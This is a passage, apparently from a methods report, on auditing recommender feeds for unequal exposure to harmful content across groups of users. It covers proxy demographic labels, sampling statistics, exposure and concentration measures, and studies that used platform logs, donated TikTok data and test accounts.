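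*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how inferring people's group from where they live can exaggerate the gap between groups. In its example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in an equally large poor one. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. Thresholding by neighbourhood labels everyone in the rich one as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, which gives a measured gap of 100 points.

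Weighting gives the right answer in that example because neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. It fails when outcomes differ by group among people with the same proxy data. If members of B see more harm than their neighbours in A, weighting attributes some of B's extra exposure to A and understates the gap. If they see less, weighting overstates it. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications, using location alone as the proxy. Thresholding exaggerated the racial gaps in approval, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

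A personalised feed depends mainly on what each person clicks, so two neighbours with the same surname can see very different content. Weighting will therefore often understate a gap in feeds. Advertising aimed at particular places is more likely to make thresholding overstate a gap.

Both distortions can occur in one dataset. Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, whose self-reported race is on record, with typical car insurance premiums for people of their age and sex in their postal area. A version of BISG that also uses first names labelled 81% of voters correctly, but it labelled nearly a third of Black voters as White. Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Mixing the groups would, by itself, have reduced the measured gap to $1.71. The gap measured with proxy labels was instead $3.42, because the labelling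 mistakes were related to where people lived and so to what they would pay. Premiums in this dataset vary only by area, age and sex, so proxy labels are unusually likely to exaggerate the gap.

*STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports other researchers' finding that BISG often labels members of racial minorities as White if they live in affluent areas. If an audit measures a harm that falls mainly on poorer people, these mistakes remove some of the least exposed members from the minority group and make the group's exposure look higher than it is.

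### What proxy labels can establish

An auditor with a list of feeds and a separate census table has no record linking any person's race to their feed. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that, in general, such data can determine only a range that contains the gap in exposure between racial groups, not its exact size.

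Suppose a platform has 100 users with the same surname and postal area, of whom 60 belong to A and 40 to B, and ten of the 100 have very harmful feeds. The data are consistent with any split of those ten between the groups, from all ten in B (a rate of 25% for B and zero for A) to all ten in A (17% for A and zero for B).

Better proxies narrow the range. Suppose there are two areas with 100 users each. The first has 95 members of B and five of A, and 20 of its users have very harmful feeds. The second has five members of B and 95 of A, and two of its users have very harmful feeds. Of these 22 users, at least 15 must belong to B, and all 22 might, so B's rate is certainly higher than A's, by between 8 and 22 percentage points. Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate made without further assumptions "fundamentally spurious", so an auditor who has only proxies should publish the range.

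Extra assumptions can produce a single figure. Xin and colleagues describe BIRDiE, a method that assumes surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded traits are known. That assumption could fail for feeds, because surnames within one broad racial category may indicate different languages or countries of origin, which can affect what people see. A sample of users who state their own race is a more direct check if the auditor measures errors in the race labels separately for people with high and low exposure.

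Proxy errors matter even when an auditor is testing only whether a gap exists. Imana and colleagues studied audits of *delivery optimisation*, in which the platform chooses who sees an advertisement from among the people the advertiser made eligible. In simulations, ignoring errors in inferred race made audits miss real differences when samples were small or the differences were modest. Correcting for known error rates recovered those differences. The correction assumes that people in the same labelled group are equally likely to have the wrong label, so it would not fix the location-linked errors in North Carolina.

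### Privacy and legal limits

The proxy methods spread in American lending because lenders must avoid discrimination in all loans but generally may not collect data on race except for mortgages, where they must record it. Regulators used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Social media companies are not subject to the lending restriction, but privacy law and users' reluctance to answer limit the data they can collect. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation treats health and ethnicity as special categories of data, which companies may process only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent.

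About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey, and those who answer differ from those who don't, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). LinkedIn also considered guessing race from members' affiliations, but rejected this because it did not want to assign anyone a race and because membership in a group's association is an unreliable sign of belonging to the group, as Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain. Meta asked some American Instagram users about their race through an outside firm, according to Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users* (2022).

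In LinkedIn's current system, one team holds estimated race probabilities and another holds data on how well recommendations worked. Encryption lets them calculate averages for each group without either team seeing both kinds of data for an identifiable member. The system then deletes the individual records. Members can opt out. LinkedIn also sets a minimum group size so that nobody can work out an individual's data from a group average, but this means that an audit cannot report on very small groups.

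Laws can limit whom an audit includes. LinkedIn leaves out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. In one test, every racial group's recommendations scored below 80% of the platform-wide average, and Osoba and colleagues think these exclusions are the most likely reason. The comparison between groups may still hold for the people included, but it gives little information about those left out.

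BISG also depends on American census categories. Osoba and colleagues point out that migration status, religion, Roma descent and African descent matter to different degrees across EU countries, which have no common definition of ethnicity. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that does not need a table of surnames by race. This removes one obstacle to using the method outside the United States, but a country still has to decide which groups to count.

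### Small groups and false alarms

Harm may fall on people who share several traits, such as teenage girls who speak a minority language. Groups quickly become tiny as traits are combined. In the job data used by Rampisela and colleagues, splitting 523 users by degree, experience and field of study gave 36 groups with a median of seven people. In the film data, the median group had 31 people.

Suppose an auditor wants to compare the share of heavily exposed users in two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

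n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares. If they are 10% and 5%, each group needs about 430 people. With 31 people in each, the auditor could reliably detect only something like 30% against 5%. Recording more posts per person does not solve this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between people.

A random sample would need 43,000 people to include about 430 from a group that makes up 1% of users, so recruiting extra members of that group is cheaper. Proxy labels increase the number of people needed. If the labels are right 80% of the time and the groups are the same size, the true shares of 10% and 5% appear as 9% and 6%, and detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,200 people per group.

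Merging groups is another solution, but the average for the merged group can again hide differences within it. For one test, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group because it had too few comparisons between the separate groups. The combined result could hide a gap that affected only Native American members.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 30 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result is

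1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, this roughly doubles the sample needed, from 430 to 870 people per group. An auditor can avoid much of that increase by naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating results from the others as tentative findings to check in new data.

Auditors should test the difference between groups directly, because it can be statistically significant even when the groups' confidence intervals overlap. LinkedIn classes a system as low in bias if all groups' intervals overlap, which can miss such differences. Suppose two groups' figures are 5% and 7.5%, each with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Their intervals overlap between 6% and 6.5%, but the margin of error on the difference is only about 2.1 points, so the gap of 2.5 points is significant.

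### Starting from the most exposed users

An auditor can also start by finding the most exposed users and then look for what they have in common. This needs no group labels at the start, and it can reveal groups that nobody thought to define, such as people who use the app mainly at night. Some training methods also try to protect the worst-served users without knowing their group (see "Changing the policy to reduce the gap").

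Suppose the auditor picks the most exposed tenth of users in one month and confirms in the next that their exposure remains high. The auditor then surveys a random sample of them and a random sample of all users. If 20% of the exposed users and 3% of all users have an eating disorder, the share of people with eating disorders who are in the most exposed tenth is

0.10 × 20% / 3% = 67%

If exposure were unrelated to eating disorders, the figure would be 10%. This design needs far fewer sensitive questions than a survey of the whole platform. A random survey of 1,000 people would include only about ten from the most exposed 1%, but an auditor who selects people by exposure can question 500 of them and 500 others. The survey cannot show whether the disorder or the exposure came first, and heavily exposed people who are unwell may be less likely to answer.

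Software can test combinations of age, language, time of use and past searches in recorded data to find groups with unusually high exposure to harmful content. It may try thousands of combinations, so some will stand out by chance. The auditor should therefore look for groups in one half of the users and check whether the same groups have high exposure in the other half.

Choosing groups by looking at which users are most exposed works only for content that the auditor counts as harmful to everyone. A person with photosensitive epilepsy may see no more flashing videos than anyone else, so they will not appear among the most exposed users unless the auditor already knows about the epilepsy.

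## Choosing how to express the gap as a number

Once the content is labeled and the users are grouped, an auditor has a table with one row per user that lists the user's group, how many items the system showed them and how many of those were harmful. To compare two groups, the auditor has to reduce these rows to a few numbers. Even with perfect labels, the choice of summary can change which group looks worse off.

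### Measures of exposure and concentration

Write n(u) for the number of items user u saw in a stated period, and d(u) for the user's dose, the number of harmful items among them. With sums taken over the users in a group, three measures describe how much the group sees:

prevalence = sum of d(u) / sum of n(u)

average dose = sum of d(u) / number of users

share above c = number of users with d(u) > c / number of users

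In *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems*, Felfernig, Garber and colleagues (2025) propose the first formula as a "Harmful Item Exposure Rate". They calculate it over all users at once, which hides any difference between users.

Two more measures describe how concentrated the harmful views are. The *Gini coefficient*, or Gini index, compares every user's dose with every other user's:

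Gini = sum of |d(u) − d(v)| over all pairs / (2 × number of users × sum of d(u))

Each pair counts twice, once in each order. The *top 1% share* is the share of all harmful views that goes to the most exposed 1% of users.

### Two groups with the same prevalence

Suppose every user sees 1,000 items in a month. In group A, each of the 1,000 users sees 20 harmful items. In group B, 950 users see 5 each and the other 50 see 300 each.

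| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2.0% | 1.98% | A, barely |
| Average dose | 20 | 19.75 | A, barely |
| Median dose | 20 | 5 | A |
| Users who see more than 10 | 100% | 5% | A |
| Users who see more than 100 | 0% | 5% | B |
| Gini coefficient within the group | 0 | 0.71 | B |
| Share borne by the group's top 1% | 1% | 15% | B |

The two threshold rows support opposite conclusions, so an auditor who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can choose the result. Graphing the share of users above every possible threshold prevents this.

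Which group is worse off depends on how harm grows with the number of harmful items a person views. If every view does the same harm, the two groups fare about equally. If harm grows with the square of the number of views, B suffers 11 times as much as A. If it grows with the square root, so that early views do more harm than later ones, A suffers 1.5 times as much as B. Existing research does not establish which of these is right, so any single measure could misidentify the worse-off group.

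### When some people see far more items

In the example everyone sees the same number of items. On a real platform, one person might see 5,000 items in a week, of which 1% are harmful, while another sees 500, of which 2% are harmful. The first has half the prevalence but five times the dose, 50 items against 10. The two measures are linked:

ratio of doses = ratio of prevalences × ratio of items seen

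5 = 0.5 × 10

An auditor should publish both factors, because a better mix of content would not reduce the second. The auditor should not adjust for time on the platform as if it were purely the user's choice. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, gripping content lengthens the visit, so the adjustment could remove part of the harm the audit is meant to measure.

Prevalence can also be calculated by pooling all views or by averaging each user's percentage, and the results can differ when some people use the system more than others. Together, these two people saw 60 harmful items out of 5,500, or 1.1%, but the average of their two percentages is 1.5%. Felfernig and colleagues pool all views for harmful items but average over users for the carbon footprint of recommended products, so a reader has to check which method a published figure uses.

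### Difference, ratio and more than two groups

An exposure gap in any of these measures can be expressed as a difference or a ratio, but the ratio is undefined if the figure it divides by is zero. In the example, the share of users who see more than 100 harmful items is five percentage points higher in B than in A, but A's share is zero, so there is no ratio of B to A. A ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts harmful or harmless items. If 2% of one feed and 4% of another are harmful, the ratio is 2, but for harmless items the shares are 98% and 96%, a ratio of 1.02. A penalty on harmful items can also move the difference and the ratio in opposite directions (see "Changing the policy to reduce the gap"). If the auditor publishes each group's own figure, readers can work out both.

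When there are many groups, auditors often report the gap between the highest and lowest values. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that random error makes this and other common summaries too large on average. For example, if 5% of users are heavily exposed in each of ten groups, and an auditor samples 100 people per group, each measured share has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The expected gap is then nearly seven points, although the true gap is zero. With 10,000 people per group, the expected gap would be about 0.7 points.

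For one summary, the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The auditor can therefore subtract the last term. A common way to get a margin of error is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data already collected. Lum and colleagues warn that this resampling adds a second source of noise, so they subtract a second correction. On a standard dataset of incomes, differences in how well a model worked for different groups were statistically significant before correction but not after.

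### Measures of concentration at Twitter

To measure inequality without demographic data, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues at Twitter (2022) tested seven metrics from economics in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*. They measured how unequally views, likes and other engagement were distributed among more than 100 million users who had tweeted in August 2021. For every kind of engagement, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95, and the top 1% of these users received more than 70% of the total.

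They recommended the share of the top X%, such as the top 1%. It was stable from sample to sample, differed clearly between distributions and was easy to explain to non-experts. Few people, by contrast, know what a change of 0.02 in a Gini coefficient means. Ratios of the top fifth to the bottom fifth were undefined for everything except views, because the bottom fifth of authors had received nothing. The same problem would arise with harmful content, which many users never see.

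The top 1% share failed one of their eight criteria because it cannot be calculated for a whole population from the figures for subgroups. In the example above, the top 1% of A and B combined is 20 people, all of them in B, who account for 15% of the harmful views. An auditor could not work this out from the two groups' own figures. Auditors should therefore calculate the share for the whole platform and report which groups the top 1% belong to.

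Lazovich and colleagues say that such measures work best where less inequality is an improvement, and that the measures supplement group comparisons without replacing them. For harmful content, less inequality is often not an improvement. If the platform showed 15 more harmful items to each of the 950 lightly exposed people in B, the group's Gini coefficient would fall from 0.71 to 0.39 and its top 1% share from 15% to 9%, although nobody would be better off. If it instead removed the five harmful items that each of those people sees now, the Gini coefficient would rise to 0.95 and the top 1% share to 20%.

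*Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether the measures can stand in for group comparisons. It used 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 175,000 Americans whose accounts researchers had matched to voter records. For each day, it compared inequality in likes and retweets among all authors with the differences between demographic groups. The two tended to rise and fall together, with rank correlations of up to 0.61 for single traits and 0.78 for pairs of traits. The link was weaker for the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, and for political affiliation alone it was not statistically significant.

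Nothing guarantees such a link. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with six people in two groups. When two of them swap what they have, the gap between the groups disappears but the Gini coefficient stays at 0.25. Their data also concern authors, as do two audits that used the coefficient to study whose posts Twitter, later X, put in people's feeds. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, the coefficient was 0.72 for the tweets that participants' friends published and 0.83 for those the ranking showed, although the margins of error were wide. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that the posts X recommended from strangers were most concentrated for right-leaning test accounts. Neither result measures who saw harmful posts. Researchers have also calculated Gini coefficients for advertisements on Facebook (see "Finding out whether the system causes the gap").

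Many fairness measures for recommenders came into use without anyone checking when they fail. Rampisela finds measures with no stated range, measures that can require division by zero, and measures whose best or worst score no system can reach. The work deals mainly with fairness to items, but the last flaw also affects the Gini coefficient when harm is rare. Suppose that 1,000 users see 200 harmful items between them in a day. Even if nobody sees more than one, 800 users see none, so the lowest possible coefficient is 0.80. If all users face the same risk and chance decides who sees what, the coefficient is about 0.83, and the top 1% of users account for about 11% of the harmful views. Over a period long enough for users to see an average of 20 harmful items each, chance alone would produce a coefficient of only about 0.13. An auditor should therefore compare a measured Gini coefficient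 or top 1% share with the value that chance would produce.

### Over-showing groups of items to groups of users

The measures so far treat harmful content as a single kind. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, offer one that handles several groups of items and several groups of users at once. It compares how much the system exposes each group of users to each group of items with a target, the exposure under an ideal policy:

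GG-F = average over all pairs of groups of (actual exposure − target exposure)²

The letters stand for group-to-group fairness, and lower scores are better.

In the paper's example, a job site recommends one job at a time to men and women. Two jobs pay well and two pay badly, all four suit everyone, and the target is to show each job a quarter of the time. If men see only the well-paid jobs and women only the badly paid ones, each well-paid job reaches men half the time, which is 0.25 above the target. Every other deviation from the target is also 0.25 in size, so GG-F is 0.25², or 0.0625. GG-F is also 0.0625 if everyone sees only the well-paid jobs, even though men and women are then treated the same. A companion measure, AG-F, compares the exposure of all users together with the target, so it is zero in the first case and 0.0625 in the second.

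For an audit of harm, the groups of items might be violence, dieting and scams. Squaring the deviations is a drawback because showing a group of users too many scams adds as much to the score as showing them too few. The unsquared deviations are more useful because they show which group of users sees too much of which content. The auditor must also choose the target. GG-F measures overall harm if the target is no harmful items, and the gap if the target for every group is the platform's average.

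GG-F averages exposure across a group's users before comparing it with the target, so it misses concentration within the group. If the two groups of items are harmful and harmless, exposure is the share of the feed and the target is the platform's average, GG-F for A and B is about 0.00000002. IG-F, another measure by Wu and colleagues, squares each user's deviation separately and is about 0.002, more than 100,000 times as much.

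### What platforms publish

Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric, and its parent company, Meta, still publishes it. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. On Instagram, the figure was 0.14–0.15%. YouTube's equivalent, the Violative View Rate, fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential.

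These figures are useful for tracking a platform as a whole, but they cannot reveal a gap, because each combines all users. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that the metric assumes impact is proportional to the number of views. On that assumption, 300 harmful posts shown to one person count the same as one harmful post shown to each of 300 people.

Facebook (2019) compared the method to air-quality stations, which measure the concentration of pollutants in samples of air but not how much any one resident breathes in. Similarly, a sample of views contains too few views from each person to measure individual doses. If a billion equally active people used a platform, a random sample of 100,000 views would include only about five pairs of views by the same person.

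A platform could also publish prevalence for separate groups of users. Pinterest's system records how many of each sampled item's views came from each country, so it can estimate prevalence by country from one sample. The same method would work for any group the platform records, but it would still miss the 50 heavily exposed people in B, because finding them requires data on individuals. As future work, Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then sampling each user's views, to estimate "user reach", the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item. User reach would be the same for A and B, since everyone in both groups sees at least one harmful item, but the same data could be used to estimate the share of users who saw more than some higher number.

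Published trends also reflect changes in both exposure and measurement. The prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to new training and procedures for reviewers. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after a stricter policy on online gambling made more videos count as violations, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Meta's figures exclude private messages.

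### When there are few harmful views

For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. If a random sample of n views contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is about 3/n, so a sample of 7,500 gives a limit of 0.04%. Two groups could both have that limit while one saw ten times as much harmful content as the other.

Small counts also make ratios unreliable. Suppose we sample 10,000 views from each of two groups and find 20 harmful views in one and 10 in the other. The measured ratio is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3. With ten times as many views and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 1.6 to 2.5. To find more harmful items with the same amount of labelling, Pinterest samples more heavily from items that a model scores as risky, then gives those items less weight in the estimate to correct for this. Dobi and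 colleagues report that samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples chosen by views alone.

Confidence intervals like these assume each view is an independent draw, which is not true when an auditor records whole feeds. If the auditor records 1,000 items from each of 100 people in group B, treating the 100,000 views as independent gives a margin of error on prevalence of about 0.09 percentage points. The correct margin is about 1.3 points, because the result depends on how many of the heavily exposed 5% the sample includes. A sample of 30 people has a 21% chance of including none of them, in which case the auditor would estimate B's prevalence at 0.5% and see no variation that might raise suspicion.

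### Time windows that hide bursts

A dose also depends on the period it covers. Someone who sees two harmful videos every day for 30 days has the same monthly dose as someone who sees 60 on one day and none on the other 29. If repetition within a short time causes the harm, the auditor needs each person's *peak dose*, the highest dose on any one day.

Daily figures for a whole group do not show whether the same people are exposed repeatedly. Suppose that each day, 3.3% of a group see more than 20 harmful videos. These might be the same people every day, or a different thirtieth of the group each day, so that everyone has one such day a month. To tell which, the auditor has to follow the same people over time and report both the share who had at least one such day and the average number of such days among them.

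Averaging over time can also hide a burst that affects everyone. Pinterest smooths its daily prevalence over seven days before deciding whether to raise an alert. If prevalence jumped from 0.2% to 0.9% for one day, the seven-day average would rise only to 0.3%. Smoothing helps avoid false alarms, but an auditor looking for harm after a violent event should keep the daily series, and if possible the hourly one.

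### Which numbers to report together

For each group, an auditor should report prevalence, average dose and the share of users above a threshold fixed in advance, all for the same period and with margins of error calculated using people as the units. Prevalence describes the mix of content in the feed, average dose also reflects how much people use the platform, and the share above the threshold shows the heavily exposed minority that both averages hide. Where bursts of exposure matter, the auditor should use a daily threshold as well as the monthly one. For the platform as a whole, the auditor should also report the share of total exposure that goes to the most exposed 1% of users and the groups those users belong to, which shows who is most heavily exposed even if the chosen threshold misses them.

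## Recording what different groups are shown

To calculate any of these figures, an auditor needs to know what appeared on each person's screen, which of it was harmful and which group the person belongs to. Hardly anyone has all three pieces of information. Platforms log every post they show but rarely have data on which users are ill or unhappy. Users can report how they feel, but they cannot remember everything they saw over a month. Researchers deal with this by joining a platform's logs to a survey, asking users to donate their data, running test accounts, or asking people what they remember seeing.

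### Platform logs joined to a survey

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed a sample of what those teenagers saw there over three months. Reuters (2025) disclosed the study, citing an internal document, in a story that the Deccan Chronicle printed as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

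The researchers looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content. This included posts that prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or discussed disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram did not ban such material, but parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta that it might harm young users. The researchers also counted a broader set of sensitive posts, covering mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering. Examples included fight videos and a close-up of a woman's lacerated neck.

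| Share of what teenagers saw | Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | Other teenagers (926) | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder-adjacent content | 10.5% | 3.3% | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Broader sensitive content | 27% | 13.6% | 13.4 | 2.0 |

The 223 teenagers made up 19% of the participants. If everyone in the study saw the same number of posts, these teenagers received 43% of the views of eating-disorder-adjacent content. Such content would then average 4.7% of the posts seen across all participants, a figure that doesn't describe either the 223 teenagers or the other participants well.

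Meta's existing screening tools would have missed most of this gap. The company had designed them to catch violations of its rules, and they failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that it thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. If the tools detected 1.5% of this content in each group and raised no false alarms, they would have put the broader sensitive content at 0.4% for one group and 0.2% for the other, a gap of 0.2 percentage points instead of 13. The researchers were not surprised by the failure, because Meta had only recently begun to build a detector for this material.

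Labelling by hand is slow, but an auditor who wants only a group's average needs few posts per person. Suppose that 10% of the average feed in a group of 223 people is harmful, and that the true share varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. Labelling 10 posts per person, or 2,230 in all, gives a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Labelling 200 per person, or 44,600 in all, reduces it only to 1.3 points, so it is better to sample more people than to label more posts from each. Finding the most heavily exposed individuals does require more posts per person, because someone whose feed is 10% harmful has a 35% chance of having no harmful posts in a sample of ten.

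Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish "the causal direction of these findings". Teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies might have looked for such posts. The study also grouped people by how they felt after using Instagram, which can produce a gap even if the system singles nobody out (see the section on choosing groups). Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, called the method robust. Radesky went further than Meta's researchers, saying that the results support the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. Radesky reasoned that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed and not from searches.

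Meta could test part of that claim with its own data, because a platform can record whether each post reached the user through a search, a followed account or a recommendation. If recommendations accounted for most of the extra body-focused posts, active searching would be a weak explanation. It would still be unclear whether the teenagers' bad feelings or the posts came first.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenage Instagram users since July 2025, and that it planned to bring what minors see into line with PG-13 film standards. He did not dispute the figures. Halving the total would be an improvement, but if exposure fell by half in both groups, the vulnerable teenagers would still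 see about three times as much as the others. It is also unclear how much of the eating-disorder-adjacent content, which Instagram allowed, counted as age-restricted.

The main drawback of this method for an outside auditor is access. A notice on Meta's document forbade distributing it inside or outside the company. Platforms decide whether to run and publish such studies, so the public may see an unrepresentative selection.

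### Donated feeds

Outsiders can get similar records from users. TikTok's app lets people download their own data, which includes links to the videos the app delivered to them. In their 2026 study of recovery videos, Griffiths and colleagues asked participants for these files and used software to look up the hashtags on each video. The software also accepted near-matches, because users misspell tags to get past moderation, for example by writing "edrec0very" with a zero. TikTok tries to block automated collection, so the team's software switched internet addresses and paused between requests as a human would.

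Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, used donated data to compare two groups. They analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, and to 49 healthy controls. The commentary *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the differences they found:

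| Type of video | Extra delivered to people with eating disorders | As a multiple of the controls' level |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| "Toxic" videos that promote eating disorders | +4,343% | 44 |

The last ratio, 44, is so large partly because healthy users hardly ever see these videos. In the 2026 study, people with eating disorders received an average of 39 videos a month with hashtags promoting the disorders. If that ratio applied here too, healthy users would receive about one each. In a simple comparison of averages, a single healthy user who saw 40 of them would then cut the ratio almost in half. The ratio for dieting videos is a tenth of the size, but it is probably based on many more videos, so it may be more reliable.

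Griffiths and colleagues also modelled how likely users were to "like" each type of video. People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than the controls to like dieting videos, as noted in the section on defining harm. This is good evidence that they did not openly ask for so many of these videos, but it does not show that TikTok ignored their behaviour. The 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues suggests that TikTok responds to passive signals such as watch time. That fits the interviews with people who lingered on videos that distressed them, but it is an inference from the small difference in likes.

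The review adds that the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they used TikTok, although people with eating disorders found it harder to stop. Differences in the mix of videos therefore probably led to similar differences in how many of each kind people saw. The 2024 study also found that people with more skewed feeds had more severe symptoms. The 2026 study found no link between symptoms and the eating-disorder videos it counted, but both studies had small samples.

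Because donated data cover individuals, they can reveal the most exposed members of a group. In the 2026 study, videos with hashtags promoting eating disorders made up 1.2% of the average participant's feed, but the median was 0.3% and the highest share was 20.2%. The participant with the highest share was not a heavy user. Nobody in the study received more than 157 such videos, so this person received at most about 780 videos in total that month, compared with an average of 5,871. This participant would rank first by share of harmful videos, but might not rank first by dose, the number of harmful videos received.

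The most serious weakness of donated data is that people choose whether to donate. Griffiths and colleagues recruited the 2026 participants through advertisements to psychology students and through Australian eating-disorder organisations, and people who are worried about their feeds may be more willing to take part. Suppose a tenth of a group have feeds that are 50% harmful and everyone else's feeds are 2% harmful. The true average is 6.8%, but if the heavily exposed people are twice as likely to donate, the average among donors is 10.7%. If nobody in the comparison group is so heavily exposed, its average is unaffected and the measured gap between the groups is too large. Donated data can also understate exposure, because people who are very ill, or ashamed of what they watch, may refuse to donate.

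The labels can also miss harmful videos, either because the videos carry no telling hashtag or because TikTok or their creators have deleted them and software can no longer look them up. If TikTok deletes the worst videos fastest, a study that collects its data late will undercount them, and the undercount will be largest for the people who saw the most of them.

### Test accounts

An auditor who cannot get platform logs or data donated by users can use test accounts. The auditor chooses each account's stated age, whom it follows and what it likes, so there is no need to infer a user's group, ask anyone about their health or have a child watch what is recommended.

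Revealing Reality's *Exploring what children can see on social media in Mexico* (2026) describes a study for 5Rights, a children's rights organisation. The research agency first interviewed 12 children in Mexico, who shared recordings of their feeds and lists of the accounts they followed. It then built test accounts on TikTok, Instagram and X, modelled on some of these children. Five accounts ran for 12 days between October 2024 and February 2025, for about five minutes a day. For the first four days, researchers in the UK, connecting through Mexico, only scrolled. For the next four they liked posts and followed accounts on a chosen theme, and for the last four they also searched for that theme.

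The researchers modelled the mental health account on a 16-year-old girl who had complained that TikTok kept showing her sad videos. On the eighth day, after less than 40 minutes of use, TikTok showed the account a video that explicitly referred to suicide. By the tenth day, almost every video was about sadness, anxiety or hopelessness. On the sexual content account, 10 of the 30 videos shown on the eighth day came from profiles that directed viewers to explicit subscription sites. X showed the violence account an uncensored picture of a murdered singer's body on the third day, before the researchers had liked anything.

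The account on eating disorders saw related content only when the researchers searched for it. 5Rights Foundation's press release, *TikTok, Instagram and X exposed Latin America’s children to violent and sexualised content*, stated that the three platforms had directed accounts towards harmful content within minutes of ordinary use. That fairly describes some of the accounts, but not this one.

The mental-health account may also not have behaved like an ordinary user. Each day, the researchers liked up to five mental-health posts and followed up to three of the accounts behind them. If the account watched about 30 videos in its five minutes, as the account on sexual content did on its eighth day, it liked up to one video in six, all on the same theme. A real teenager might like a sad video, then a football clip and a friend's dance, which would give the system a much weaker signal. The same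 criticism applies to research at Dublin City University that used accounts posing as young men. Such studies can show how the system responds to a script, but typical users may not behave like the script. This criticism should be taken seriously because, in a simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, random clicking led to more extreme recommendations than choosing by preference.

The accounts in Mexico also started with a history, because each began by following a sample of what a real child followed. Revealing Reality chose some of the children because they had already seen certain kinds of content, and modelled the accounts on those whose experiences best matched its themes. A feed on X mixes posts from followed accounts with recommendations, so the picture of the singer's body may have come from an account the child had chosen.

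Chance also affects the results when each theme has only one long-running account. If that account is shown a video about suicide, the 95% confidence interval for the share of identical accounts that would be shown one runs from 2.5% to 100%. Revealing Reality acknowledges that its accounts can reveal what platforms may show a child, but not how often or to how many children. A single case is enough to establish that a platform's safeguards can fail, but not to measure an exposure gap.

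The study also included a second set of accounts, registered with the children's real ages. All the children interviewed had been using accounts that listed them as adults. Platforms blocked some searches on the child-age accounts, but the account focused on violence was shown graphic posts at almost the same intensity as its adult counterpart. The child-age accounts ran for only two days, and the researchers engaged with harmful themes much sooner than on the adult accounts. Differences between the two sets could come from the registered age or from how the researchers used the accounts. Similarities are also hard to interpret, because the earlier engagement might have offset some real protection for children.

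A study can avoid most of these problems by running many accounts in matched pairs that differ in only one respect. To test the effect of age, an auditor could give 100 accounts the same follow list and script, and register half of them as 14-year-olds and half as adults. The experiment on X during the 2024 US election compared many left-leaning profiles with many right-leaning ones. Scripts can also copy the recorded behaviour of real users, including what they skip.

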